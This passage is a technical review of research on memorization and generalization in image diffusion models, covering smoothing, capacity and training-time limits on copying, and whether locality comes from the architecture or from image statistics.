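The average of two photographs is usually a double exposure, with both subjects faintly visible. Scarvelis and colleagues acknowledge that averages of training images are a poor model of most image data, and they therefore used a latent space for faces. There, the average of two codes can decode to a single plausible face.

Farghly and colleagues compared the two settings on MNIST. In a 32-dimensional latent space, they smoothed the exact score of 100 examples of the digit 4. With slight smoothing, the sampler copied training images, and with wider smoothing it generated new digits that were still recognisable as 4s. Adding noise directly to the latent codes degraded the images much sooner.

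The same kind of smoothing worked much less well in pixel space. One test used 16 images of a bright spot at different positions around a circle. The average of two of these images has two faint spots, not one spot halfway between. Smoothing equally in all directions kept samples only slightly closer to the surface formed by the true set of images than adding noise did. Smoothing along that surface kept them much closer, although the advantage shrank as the spot became narrower and the surface more sharply curved. On MNIST digits as raw pixels, smoothing equally in all directions eventually made the images blurry, and smoothing along the surface reduced the blurring.

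Smoothing can therefore produce good new images if it acts along the data surface or in a space where averages make sense. Both approaches rely on information that is not in the exact score. Farghly and colleagues built the true surface into their better blur, and their latent space came from an autoencoder already trained on digits. They conclude that for a network working on pixels, suitable smoothing directions would have to come from the network's own biases, and they suggest that convolution and attention might supply them. They did not test this on the networks that practical image generators use.

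For real images, the smoothing account also lacks the image-by-image predictions that support the locality account. Hunt and colleagues list smoothness among several proposed biases that had not led to highly accurate predictions of what trained networks generate. Niedoba and colleagues consider patch-based formulas the most accurate approximations available.

### Impossible images

A sample between two training examples is an improvement only if the population includes points there. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal et al., 2024) defines a hallucination as a sample that has zero or negligible probability under the real data distribution. It attributes many hallucinations to mode interpolation, in which a model generates points directly between two nearby peaks, or modes, of the data distribution.

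Their simplest case is a one-dimensional distribution made of separate Gaussian peaks. A trained model also generated samples in the gaps between neighbouring peaks, where the true density is almost zero. They drew 100 million samples for each histogram to make the distribution in the gaps visible. They propose that this happens because the network learns a smoother score than the true one, which should change abruptly between peaks.

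The same smoothing can thus produce both useful novelty and errors. In the square example of He and colleagues, the samples along the edges are correct if the population is the outline of a square, and hallucinations if it consists of four separate points. The training points are the same in both cases, so no smoothing rule can be right for both populations.

Interpolation explains some impossible images better than others. Averaging the pixels of two pairs of trousers would produce faint, overlapping legs. A fully formed third leg fits better with Kamb and Ganguli's account, in which distant parts of the image develop independently.

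## The view that limited capacity and training time prevent copying

The explanations so far concern the function that a network learns in place of the exact denoiser. A simpler possibility is that the network fails to learn the exact denoiser because it has too few parameters to store its training images, or because training ends before it has stored them. Longer training will make the network start to copy if time was the only limit, but not if the network is too small.

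### Early evidence for a capacity limit

In 2023 TaeHo Yoon and colleagues stated the capacity view in the title of a workshop paper, *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize When They Fail to Memorize*. They also proposed a test for copies that several later studies adopted. A generated image counts as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Comparing two distances avoids false alarms from blurry or plain images, which are fairly close to many training images at once. But if the training set contains two nearly identical photographs, a copy of one is close to both, and the test misses it.

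Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, applied this test to the network design of Karras and colleagues. When they trained it on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, they found no copies among 10,000 generated images at any point in training. Copies stayed rare with 20,000 or 10,000 training images and became noticeable with 5,000 or 2,000. When they trained ten times longer with 1,000 images, more than 90% of the outputs were copies, but with 5,000 training images the network still failed to reproduce a large share of them.

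To compare networks, Gu and colleagues estimated the largest dataset for which at least 90% of the generated images are copies:

| Network and images | Largest dataset with 90% copies |
|---|---|
| Standard network, 32 × 32 pixels | About 1,000 |
| Standard network, 16 × 16 pixels | Just over 4,000 |
| Standard network, 8 × 8 pixels | About 8,000 |
| 2.5 times as wide, 32 × 32 pixels | About 5,000 |
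| 6 times as many blocks, 32 × 32 pixels | Between 1,000 and 2,000 |

Smaller images and wider networks make copying easier, as expected if limited capacity prevents it. Increasing depth by adding blocks had a less regular effect, first raising the threshold and then lowering it.

But parameter counts do not explain these thresholds. The widest network had about 219 million parameters, while the CIFAR-10 training set contains 154 million pixel values. By this rough count the network could have stored all 50,000 images, yet the share of copies among its outputs reached 90% only when it was trained on about 5,000 images or fewer.

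Gu and colleagues also gave the training images random labels and trained a network to use them. With all 50,000 images, the share of generated images that were copies rose from 0% to more than 65%, so networks of this kind can evidently store many more images than they normally reproduce. The labels probably have this effect because they divide the dataset into small groups, which leaves the network fewer images to tell apart within each group.

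Zhang and colleagues compared trained networks with the exact denoiser. When the training set was small enough, the network and the exact denoiser generated very similar images from the same noise, and the network's training loss reached its theoretical minimum, so these networks had learned the exact denoiser. Zhang and colleagues attribute the new images that appear with larger datasets to a lack of capacity. But a network whose loss has levelled off may still start copying much later, so the absence of copies at the end of one training run does not show that the network is too small.

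### When copying has the lower loss

A network with enough capacity to memorize some of its training examples could instead use that capacity to model the distribution they were drawn from. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) examines which use gives the lower training loss.

The data are N examples from K well-separated Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, each with variance s² in every direction. The model is the best denoiser for a mixture of M Gaussians, where M is the model's capacity. Training adjusts the Gaussians' centres and their shared variance. The model can represent the best denoiser for the population when M = K, and the exact denoiser of the training set when M = N and the shared variance is zero.

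For values of M in between, Buchanan and colleagues define a partly memorising denoiser, which stores only M of the training examples. They hypothesise that a trained model copies if this denoiser has a lower training loss than the best denoiser for the population.

Both losses are easy to estimate when the noise is low enough that the exact denoiser makes almost no error on training examples. The population's best denoiser recognises the cluster and then acts as a Wiener filter within it, so its expected squared error is

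d · s²σ²/(s² + σ²)

The partly memorising denoiser makes almost no error on the examples it has stored. For any other example, it returns stored examples from the same cluster. If it returns a single one, the expected squared error is 2ds², because both examples deviate from the cluster's centre. If it averages many, the output is close to the centre and the error is about ds². Since a share 1 − M/N of the examples is not stored, the average error is

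C · (1 − M/N) · ds², with C between 1 and 2

At a single noise level, the two losses are equal when

M = N · (1 − σ²/(C(s² + σ²)))

With σ = s and C = 2, the crossover is at M = 0.75N. Actual training combines many noise levels, which changes the fraction, but the crossover remains proportional to N.

Buchanan and colleagues tested this by training models with many combinations of N, d and K. At least half of the generated samples were copies once M reached about 0.8N. Predictions of M/N for combinations held out from the fit had a mean squared error of at most 0.0002, or a typical error of about 0.014. The theory predicts that the threshold is proportional to N, but the value 0.8 depends on noise-level weights that Buchanan and colleagues fitted to the observed transitions. They saw a similar transition in artificial images made by colouring FashionMNIST pictures at random.

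The result is hard to apply to image generators because nobody knows how many training images a given UNet can store. It also compares only the losses of two possible solutions and does not account for how long training takes to reach them.

### Copying starts later with more data

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) followed networks throughout very long training runs. They trained UNets on 128 to 32,768 CelebA faces, reduced to 32 × 32-pixel greyscale images. At 40 points during each run, they generated 10,000 images, measured the Fréchet inception distance and counted copies with the one-third test.

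With a network of 4 million parameters, image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copies appeared later, at around 300 steps per training image, which works out to about 307,000 steps for 1,024 faces. In the run with 1,024 faces, the network produced no copies at 190,000 steps, but 47% of its images were copies at 1.62 million.

The time between the network generating good images and starting to copy therefore grows with the size of the dataset. By these figures, if trained on fewer than about 330 images, this network would start to copy before its image quality levelled off.

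Copying starts later on larger datasets even when networks see each image equally often. Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks on datasets of 128 to 512 images, using the whole dataset at every step, and the number of steps before copying began still grew in proportion to the dataset size. The delay therefore does not arise only because a network that uses a fixed number of images per step sees each one less often when the dataset is larger.

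In networks with 1 to 16 million parameters, the training time needed to generate good images and the training time before copying began were both inversely proportional to the network's width. Making the network wider therefore did not change the dataset size at which the two times coincide. Bonnaire and colleagues expect a separate capacity limit at a much larger dataset size, above which a network would never copy. They could not observe this limit directly, but the dataset size needed to avoid copies increased when they trained for three or eight times as long.

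*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) independently found the same pattern in much larger networks. Its UNets had about 500 million parameters and were trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. The largest of these datasets contains about 50 million pixel values, so the networks had at least roughly ten parameters per value. A shortage of parameters therefore doesn't plausibly explain the absence of copies.

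The networks nevertheless produced new images first and copies later, and the delay was again proportional to dataset size. After 262,144 steps, the share of copies ranged from 1% for the largest dataset to 100% for the smaller ones. The network trained on 16,384 images reached its best Fréchet inception distance, 5.4, at about the time copying began. None of the images it generated at that point was a copy.

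Favero and colleagues found the same proportionality in a 165-million-parameter diffusion model for text, trained on 64 to 1,024 passages of 256 characters each. They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, on 8,192 captioned images, and it too overfit as training continued.

This timing rule does not fully explain the earlier results of Gu and colleagues. They trained on each dataset for the same number of passes, so the number of training steps grew in proportion to dataset size. If dataset size affected only when copying starts, copies should have appeared after about the same number of passes for every dataset. Instead, they stayed rare for datasets of 10,000 or more examples. More data must also slow the spread of copying once it has begun, or eventually exceed the network's capacity.

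### Why single examples take longer to learn

Bonnaire and colleagues explain the two timescales with a simplified network that has p hidden units. Its first layer of weights is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the second. This is called a random-features model. Its output is linear in the adjustable weights, so the training loss is shaped like a bowl. Along each of the bowl's main directions, gradient descent reduces the distance to the minimum by a factor of

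exp(−λτ)

where τ is the training time and λ is the learning speed for that direction. For example, at τ = 5 a direction with λ = 1 has less than 1% of the distance left to cover, while one with λ = 0.01 still has 95%. Stopping at this point means that the network has learned the first direction and almost nothing of the second.

Bonnaire and colleagues calculated these speeds for N Gaussian examples in d dimensions, with p much larger than N and N much larger than d. The network learns d of the directions quickly, at a speed that does not depend on N, and this lowers the loss equally on training and unseen data. It learns another N directions slowly, at a speed proportional to 1/N. As it learns these, the training loss keeps falling but the loss on unseen data rises, because the network is fitting individual examples. The remaining directions affect neither loss. Doubling the dataset therefore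 doubles the time before the network fits individual examples.

When N exceeds p, the model has too few adjustable weights to fit every example, so capacity rather than training time prevents copying. Either limit can therefore apply to the same model, depending on the size of the network, the size of the dataset and the length of training.

Favero and colleagues give a more general argument that does not assume Gaussian data. At low noise, the exact score differs from the population score mainly in a small region around each training example, where it points inwards with a strength of about 1/σ. Only one in N noisy training inputs falls in any one of these regions, so each region contributes about 1/N of the training signal. Favero and colleagues prove that the time needed to learn this local pull is at least proportional to

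N/σ^ν

The exponent ν is 1 for simple ReLU networks and 2 for random-features models, so halving the noise level doubles the minimum time for the former and quadruples it for the latter. The score therefore takes longest to learn at the lowest noise levels, where a sampler needs a close approximation of the exact score to end on a training example.

The proof covers networks whose weights barely change during training, which keeps the learning speeds fixed. In experiments on networks with one hidden layer, Favero and colleagues found the predicted dependence on both N and σ, including when the weights changed substantially.

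### Learning rates that are too large for the exact score

Even unlimited training would not lead to the exact denoiser if the training method were unstable there. *Taking a Big Step* (Wu, Marion and colleagues, 2025) studies this possibility through the learning rate η, which sets the size of each training step.

Near a minimum where the loss has curvature λ, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the weights' displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and a curvature of 15, the factor is −0.5, so the weights jump across the minimum but end up closer to it. With a curvature of 30, the factor is −2 and they move further away. Gradient descent can therefore settle only at minima with a curvature below 2/η.

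The exact score changes abruptly between neighbouring training examples when the noise is low. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a network with one hidden layer and one-dimensional data, any minimum of the training loss that closely approximates such a function must have high curvature. If the learning rate η exceeds a threshold proportional to the noise variance σ², training cannot settle arbitrarily close to the exact score.

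However, the guaranteed distance is tiny. It depends on a limit that Wu and colleagues place on the network's weights, and with the limit they suggest, the guaranteed gap in the loss shrinks roughly as σ²⁰. The theorem alone therefore does not rule out a network that copies almost perfectly.

Their experiments show a much larger effect. They trained networks on ten points in the plane, making proportionally more passes through the data at smaller learning rates. Generated samples lay close to the training points at a learning rate of 0.05, but at a learning rate of 2 they spread out and resembled samples from a Gaussian fitted to the training data. A very large learning rate prevents the learned score from bending sharply, so the score is nearly linear, and the best linear score is the one the Wiener filter implies.

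Wu and colleagues point out that avoiding copies in this way does not guarantee better samples. The learning rate is also not enough to explain why practical image networks avoid copying. Networks that Bonnaire and colleagues and Favero and colleagues trained at ordinary learning rates throughout still started to copy when the dataset was small enough and training was long enough.

### Sweeps over data, models and training settings

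Marion and Wu examined these influences together on CIFAR-10, varying the dataset from 2,048 to 16,384 images, the UNet from 3 million to 201 million parameters, the batch size (images per training step) from 16 to 128, and the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0004. They took copying to begin when the loss on unseen images separated from the training loss. They measured fidelity with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares the features of generated and real images along many directions, and recorded its best value before copying began.

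| Larger value of | Start of copying | Best fidelity before copying |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | Later, in proportion | Better |
| Model size | Earlier | Better |
| Batch size | Earlier, in proportion | Worse |
| Learning rate | Later, after allowing for the larger steps | Better |

The ratio of capacity to data does not easily explain the first two rows. More data lowers the ratio and a larger model raises it, and they have opposite effects on copying, as expected, but both improve fidelity. A larger network is therefore more prone to copying and also better at producing new images before it copies.

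Marion and Wu's result for batch size conflicts with the earlier tests of repetition. They found that doubling the batch halved the number of steps before copying, so the start of copying depended on how often the network had seen each image. Bonnaire and colleagues found that the number of steps still grew with the dataset even when every step used all the images. Favero and colleagues also report that batch size made almost no difference in their small networks.

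Both findings could be right for different batch sizes. With 16 images per step, the direction of each step is very noisy, and a larger batch makes it more reliable. Once the batch is large, adding more images to it improves the direction very little, and only more steps help. Marion and Wu did not test batches above 128, and the other studies did not include a matching sweep on large image networks. In all three studies, however, the training time before copying starts grows in proportion to the amount of data when the batch size is fixed.

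Marion and Wu found that the distance between generated and real images fell, rose and fell again during training, a pattern known as double descent. They had expected it to fall until copying began and then rise. They saw the pattern in both the sliced Wasserstein distance and the Fréchet inception distance, when comparing generated images with either training or unseen images, so ordinary overfitting does not explain it. For part of the run, the network had a low training loss but generated a distribution far from the real one.

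Marion and Wu checked whether the network was learning different noise levels at different times, but found no clear pattern in the losses at separate noise levels. They also point to a similar rise and fall in Bonnaire and colleagues' CelebA results. The effect did not appear in similar experiments on ImageNet, and its cause is unknown.

### What a time limit leaves unexplained

Marion and Wu conclude from these results that the question of why large diffusion models avoid copying is largely settled. The time needed to start copying grows in proportion to the dataset's size, so with a large dataset it exceeds any practical training time. They argue that researchers should now ask what networks learn before copying starts and why it produces good images.

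The first part of this position is well supported for datasets of up to about 33,000 images. For larger datasets it is an extrapolation, and Marion and Wu call it a conjecture for most practical systems. At 300 steps per image, Bonnaire and colleagues' 4-million-parameter network would train for 300 million steps before it began copying from a dataset of one million faces. Commercial generators train on far more images, but they are also much larger, and larger networks begin to copy sooner.

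The rule also does not account for duplicate training images. Favero and colleagues argue that the time needed to learn an example depends on its share of the training data. An image that appears 100 times has 100 times the share of one that appears once, so a network should learn to reproduce it about 100 times sooner. A large dataset can therefore delay copying for most images without protecting the duplicated ones, which may partly explain why deployed models reproduce some training images.

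The second part of the position is also sound, because limited training time explains only why the network doesn't produce copies. Early stopping gives good new images only if the network learns the right things before it learns individual examples, and the timing rule does not guarantee this.

Favero and colleagues show how this can fail, using strings of symbols from an artificial grammar. Each string starts from one hidden symbol. Rules replace it with a pair of symbols, then replace each of those with another pair, and so on for a fixed number of levels. Because the rules are known, a computer can check whether each generated string is valid as well as whether it is a copy.

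One version has 16 symbols at each level, four possible rules for each symbol and three levels of rules. This gives 262,144 valid strings of eight symbols. Earlier work by the same group had estimated that learning all the rules takes about 4,096 examples.

A network trained on 16,384 strings learned the grammar before it started to copy, and fewer than 15% of the strings it generated broke the rules. A network trained on 256 strings generated mostly valid strings only once it was copying its training data. Before that, its output was new but usually broke the rules. Stopping training early would have prevented copying in both cases but given good results only in the first.

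When the grammar had five levels of rules and the training set had 1,024 strings, the network learned the lowest levels, which govern short stretches of the string, but followed the two highest levels only when it began to copy. Its earlier strings therefore had correct parts that didn't fit together, like a picture of trousers with three well-formed legs. Favero and colleagues saw similar inconsistencies in faces generated by networks trained on 2,048 CelebA images.

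Two networks trained on separate sets of these strings also gave similar outputs until copying began, even though neither had learned the whole grammar. The same was true of two networks trained on separate sets of 2,048 faces. Agreement between separately trained networks therefore shows that they have learned something common to both datasets, but not that they have learned enough to produce good samples.

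The random-features analysis does not explain what networks learn from photographs either. Its data come from a single Gaussian, whose score is linear, so the network only has to learn a linear function before it starts fitting individual examples. Real images also contain edges, textures and objects, and the analysis does not show which of these a UNet learns early or why.

When Kadkhodaie and colleagues shuffled the pixels in images of faces, the network denoised much worse, even though the number of images, the distances between them and the number of parameters stayed the same. How well the network learns must therefore also depend on how well its architecture suits the arrangement of pixels in real images.

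## Does locality come from the network or from the images?

Trained networks, including the diffusion transformer that Niedoba and colleagues measured, are more local than their architectures require. Kamb and Ganguli treat locality as a constraint that comes with convolution. Artem Lukoianov, Chenyang Yuan, Justin Solomon and Vincent Sitzmann dispute this in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (NeurIPS 2025). They argue that locality comes from correlations between pixels in the training images, and that quite different networks learn it for that reason.

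### Locality in the Wiener filter

Each row of the Wiener filter is the sensitivity field of one output pixel, with one weight per input pixel. Lukoianov and colleagues assume that a network's sensitivity field is the same for every input image. Such a network is linear, and the best linear denoiser is the Wiener filter, so the filter's rows predict the network's sensitivity fields.

The weights depend on how strongly pixels are correlated, not on how far apart they are. Consider two pixels with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. At σ = 1, the filter estimates the first pixel as 0.37 times its own noisy value plus 0.28 times the other's. At σ = 0.1, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04. If the pixels were uncorrelated, the second weight would be zero at every noise level.

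Averaging a pixel with a correlated one cancels some of the noise, which helps when the noise is strong but helps little when it is weak and the pixel's own value is already reliable. In varied photographs, the most strongly correlated pixels are neighbours. The filter's fields are therefore compact and shrink as the noise falls, like the patch sizes that Kamb and Ganguli measured.

### Fields in trained networks

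Lukoianov and colleagues measured the sensitivity field of the central pixel in two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a UNet without self-attention and a diffusion transformer. Averaged over 32 samples, both networks' fields resembled the corresponding row of the Wiener filter when compared by eye. The resemblance depended on what the networks were trained to predict. At high noise, networks trained to predict the clean image had the expected wide fields, while those trained to predict the noise had much narrower ones. The researchers attribute the narrower fields to numerical error.

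The fields looked different on CelebA-HQ, where every face has the same size and position. For a pixel near the left eye, the field followed long-range correlations, such as those between the two eyes. A pixel near the centre of the image had a differently shaped field. A square patch with the same shape at every pixel cannot describe these fields.

Lukoianov and colleagues also changed the correlations directly. They chose a fixed region of the image in the shape of the letter W and added one random colour to the whole region in each CIFAR-10 image:

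edited image = y + γ · c · s

Here s is 1 inside the W and 0 elsewhere, c is a random colour with components between −1 and 1, and γ sets the strength. The average image stays the same, but all the pixels in the W tend to vary together. For both γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, new UNets trained on the edited images showed a W in their sensitivity fields when the noise was weak enough relative to the added pattern.

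A faint edit can have this effect because it changes many pixels in the same way. For a W of n pixels, it adds a variance of γ²/3 to each pixel and nγ²/3 along the W pattern as a whole. With γ = 0.1 and n = 100, these variances are 0.0033 and 0.33. Lukoianov and colleagues call such edits imperceptible, which is plausible for γ = 0.1 but not for γ = 0.5.

This is strong evidence that the images shape the sensitivity field, because the architecture stayed the same. But the correlations cannot be the whole cause. The exact denoiser uses the same training images and has a lower training loss than the Wiener filter, yet it isn't local. Lukoianov and colleagues found that its sensitivity field on CIFAR-10 resembled the networks' at high noise, differed from theirs at intermediate noise, and became extremely large at low noise.

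At low noise, a new image falls in a gap between training inputs, where the exact denoiser returns the nearest training image. Lukoianov and colleagues suggest that a trained network instead keeps the patterns that the noise has barely affected, as the Wiener filter does. The images determine which patterns those are, but the network's architecture or training must explain why it keeps them instead of returning a training image.

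### Replacing square patches with masks

Lukoianov and colleagues used the Wiener filter to build a local denoiser without measuring a trained network. For each output pixel p and noise level, they take the pixel's row of the filter and keep the input pixels whose weight is at least 2% of the largest weight in the row. The result is a mask m(p), with ones for the pixels they keep and zeros for the rest. The denoiser is

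D(x, σ)[p] = Σᵢ wᵢ(p) · yᵢ[p], with wᵢ(p) ∝ exp(−‖m(p) ⊙ (x − yᵢ)‖²/2σ²)

where ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. This is Kamb and Ganguli's local formula with a mask in place of the square patch. The mask can have any shape, including separate regions around the two eyes, and each pixel has its own. Lukoianov and colleagues also tried comparing shifted copies of the training images, as the equivariant formula does, but this took longer and did not improve the results.

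They use ones and zeros instead of the filter's actual weights because they proved that the size of a nonzero weight doesn't change the best denoiser. Multiplying a noisy pixel by a known nonzero number neither adds nor removes information about the clean image.

They tested the formulas by generating images from 128 starting noises in 10 sampling steps and comparing them with the images from a UNet without self-attention. The table gives the mean r².

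| Denoiser | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's formula | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Masks from the Wiener filter | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Same UNet, different initial weights | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

A negative r² means the formula predicts the network's image worse than a uniform image of the average pixel value would. The masks give the best formula on all three datasets. They also reach an r² of 0.76 on the animal photographs of AFHQ, compared with 0.60 for the Wiener filter, and 0.52 on FashionMNIST, compared with 0.45.

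The plain Wiener filter does surprisingly well against recent formulas that modify the exact denoiser, but it is not clearly better than all of them. Lukoianov and colleagues write that it outperforms them all, but in their own table, Kamb and Ganguli's formula is slightly ahead on CelebA-HQ. An earlier version of their paper also included Niedoba and colleagues' method, which had a higher r² than the Wiener filter on CIFAR-10 (0.52 against 0.41) but also a larger mean squared error (0.049 against 0.032).

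The scores are also much lower than those in Kamb and Ganguli's paper, where the median r² for a CIFAR-10 UNet was 0.90. The two groups used different networks, numbers of sampling steps and averages. The score for the exact denoiser, which has no settings to tune, also fell, from 0.41 to −0.55. Much of the difference must therefore come from the test rather than from a poor implementation of Kamb and Ganguli's formula.

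The masks still require one choice, the 2% cutoff, and the results are sensitive to it. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, raising the cutoff from 0.5% to 5% increased r² from 0.40 to 0.77. On MNIST, r² fell from 0.49 to 0.21 over the same range, so Lukoianov and colleagues used 0.5% there and on FashionMNIST. The size of the masks therefore still depends partly on agreement with a trained network, although their shapes come from the covariance.

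The formula generates new images, but on photographs they are closer to the training images than the network's are. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from the nearest training image was 0.040 for the formula and 0.079 for the network.

### The same faces, different UNets

In May 2026, Levine and Weiss replied with the opposite experiment in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, keeping the images fixed and changing the architecture. They trained five UNets on the same 1,000 CelebA faces for 500 passes through the data, then generated images from the same starting noise. Each additional pooling layer shrinks the image further inside the network, so each output pixel can depend on a larger area of the input.

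| UNet | Generated images |
|---|---|
| Three pooling layers (standard) | New, fairly realistic faces |
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training images |
| Two pooling layers | Highly distorted faces |
| Three pooling layers, fewer channels | Blurred faces |
| Three pooling layers, circular padding | Images that ignore the normal positions of facial features |

All five networks had access to the same correlations, so the correlations alone cannot determine what a network generates. The last two networks also had the same reach as the standard one, so reach alone cannot determine it either. Levine and Weiss conclude that a model generates good new images only if its architecture suits the distribution it is meant to learn.

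The experiment is weaker evidence about where locality comes from. Levine and Weiss compared the generated images but not the sensitivity fields, so the network with four pooling layers might have been as local as the standard one when denoising unseen faces. Training time could also explain the difference, since larger networks start to copy sooner and an additional pooling stage usually adds parameters. With only 1,000 training images, the standard network might also have copied them if it had trained longer.

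### What restricted denoisers generate

Levine and Weiss support their argument with theorems about three simpler architectures.

A linear denoiser learns the Wiener filter, so it generates the same Gaussian distribution for any two datasets that share a mean and covariance. Levine and Weiss showed this by training one linear denoiser on CelebA and another on images the first had generated. The two denoisers produced very similar images from the same noise. If a linear denoiser must compress its input to K numbers, it keeps only the K principal components with the most variance. With K = 10 or 100, the generated faces kept their broad shapes and colours but lost fine detail.

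The theorem shows that the distribution generated by a polynomial denoiser of degree d depends on the data only through averages of products of up to 2d pixel values, because fitting the polynomial by least squares uses no other information about the data. It also shows that the log density of the generated images is a polynomial of degree d + 1, since the score is the gradient of the log density. For example, a denoiser of degree 3 gives a log density of degree 4, which can have two peaks.

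The argument for the second part has a gap, because it assumes that the best polynomial denoiser is exactly the score of a single distribution at every noise level. Linear denoisers meet this condition, since adding noise to a Gaussian gives another Gaussian. But adding noise to a density whose logarithm is a polynomial of degree 4 generally gives a density whose logarithm is not a polynomial. For higher degrees, the result is therefore better read as an approximation.

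On CelebA, a degree-27 polynomial denoiser produced some copies and some new images. When Levine and Weiss applied polynomials to patches that shrank as the noise fell, they still did not get high-quality new images. Locality therefore leads to such images only when the function is flexible enough.

The third architecture compresses each input into h numbers and expands them into an image. Its outputs must lie on a surface of at most h dimensions, so it cannot match data that vary in more than h ways. Levine and Weiss tested this with fully connected networks, which have no built-in locality. With 1,000 hidden units, the network reproduced its 1,000 training faces. With 500 or 100, it generated new images, which had less detail at 100 than at 500. A network can therefore produce new images without built-in locality, although these images were not good.

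The theorem does not explain why the narrower networks stopped copying. A single curve can pass through any finite number of images, so even h = 1 would not rule out copying all 1,000 faces. The theorem also has little bearing on UNets, because their shortcuts carry information around the narrowest layer.

### Transformers learn to be local

Transformers are a better test of whether locality requires convolution, because self-attention connects every part of the image. An, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers*, trained the same transformer on 10, 1,000 and 100,000 images. With 10 images, all positions attended to much the same combination of positions, whereas with 100,000, each attended mainly to its neighbours. Since the architecture allowed both patterns, the amount of data determined which one the network learned.

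An and colleagues then imposed locality by restricting the first six of the transformer's 12 attention layers to windows of 3 × 3 to 13 × 13 positions. On six datasets, this narrowed the gap in denoising accuracy between training images and unseen ones. For a small transformer trained on 10,000 CelebA faces, the Fréchet inception distance improved from 9.7 to 8.5. Restricting the last six layers instead worsened it to 18.1. With 100,000 images, restricting the early layers made little difference and sometimes slightly worsened the results. Built-in locality therefore helps most when the network has too few images to learn locality well.

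Larger transformers also rely on distant connections. *Exploring Diffusion Transformer Designs via Grafting* (2025) examined DiT-XL/2, a transformer with 28 attention layers that reads an image as a sequence of 256 patches. In 15 of the layers, more than half of the attention fell within 32 places of the current patch in the sequence, compared with about 24% if attention were uniform. But replacing all the attention layers with versions limited to a sliding window worsened the Fréchet inception distance from 2.27 to 53.9.

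The useful part of the image can also change from one input to the next. Kang, Chen and Cheng (2026), in *How Do DiTs Denoise?*, restricted a trained transformer to selected patches and measured how much its denoising error grew. At low noise, choosing patches by a transformer's attention on the particular noisy image worked best, ahead of choosing by distance, by average sensitivity or by the Wiener filter's weights. At high noise, choosing the nearest patches worked as well or better.

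These results show a limit of Lukoianov and colleagues' masks, which are the same for every input. They also support the general idea that the images determine what is useful. Kang and colleagues found that patches selected by a transformer with 131 million parameters also helped a separately trained one with 459 million.

### When nearby pixels are enough

Covariance describes only some of the relationships between pixels. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation*, give a more general account of when an image can be denoised locally. They divide a noisy image into a small patch A, a ring B around it and the rest of the image, C. They measure the conditional mutual information between A and C, which is how much C reveals about A once B is known. If it is zero, the best denoiser for A can ignore C. This quantity depends only on the distribution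 of images and the noise, not on any network.

Noise can make distant pixels more useful. In a clean picture of a zebra, the ring of pixels around a patch already shows stripes, so the rest of the animal adds little. With some noise, the stripes may be unrecognisable in the ring but still detectable across the whole image. With enough noise, they are undetectable even across the whole image, and distant pixels no longer help.

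Liu and colleagues assume that the image's class explains at least a fixed share of the dependence between distant regions. They prove that, under this assumption, local denoising fails only while the image's class is becoming fixed, the transition that Biroli and colleagues call speciation. This fits Niedoba and colleagues' finding that patch-based averages and the exact denoiser differ mainly at intermediate noise levels.

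*Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) had already observed this overlap in two pretrained transformers, DiT-XL and Stable Diffusion 3. Its local denoisers were the same networks with attention restricted to a small window around each patch. They were only approximately local, because information could still spread between windows through successive layers. In Stable Diffusion 3, Liu and colleagues found that restricting attention changed the predictions less when the network also received a description of the image, evidently because the description supplied some of the information that would otherwise have come from distant patches.

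### An experiment that could decide

The dispute combines three questions: what locality a network can express, what locality helps it denoise the images, and what training finds. In Marion and Wu's description, the architecture determines which functions are available and the optimiser selects among them. The images determine which of those functions denoise well.

Architecture strictly limits what a network can express. Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet, which has a 17 × 17 receptive field, could not learn to link two distant eyes. Levine and Weiss's UNet with two pooling layers may have failed for a similar reason. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) assumes that the architecture is local and equivariant, and derives the best denoisers for discrete data under that assumption.

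The Wiener filter's rows and Liu and colleagues' theory are about which patterns are useful for a given set of images. The W experiment shows that training can find a pattern that the images make useful, if the network can express it. An and colleagues' comparison of dataset sizes is also about what training finds, because the transformer could have learned either attention pattern in each case.

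To separate these influences, researchers would need to train several architectures on each of several versions of CIFAR-10. The architectures could be a ResNet with a small receptive field, a UNet with zero padding, one with circular padding, a transformer and a fully connected network. The versions could be the original, one with the added W, and one with the pixels of every image shuffled in the same random order.

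If the images determine locality, all the networks that can express the useful field should learn similar fields on each dataset, and those fields should change with the dataset. If the architecture determines it, each network should learn the same kind of field on all three datasets, and that kind should differ between networks.

The rearranged images would be the most informative, because their correlated pixels are scattered across the image. Kadkhodaie and colleagues' results with shuffled faces suggest that convolution makes scattered fields hard to learn. A transformer that treats each pixel separately and learns its position codes from scratch starts with no information about which pixels are neighbours. It should therefore do equally well on both versions, with compact fields on the ordinary images and scattered fields on the rearranged ones.

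The networks would need similar numbers of parameters and several random initialisations each. Researchers would also have to measure the fields, the loss on unseen images and the share of copies throughout training. Published experiments cover only parts of this grid. Lukoianov and colleagues trained a UNet on original and edited images but compared it with a transformer only on the originals. Levine and Weiss varied the UNet on one small dataset. An and colleagues varied both the attention windows and the dataset, but all six datasets contained ordinary photographs, in which neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

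## Where networks depart from the exact score, and whether noisy targets are the cause

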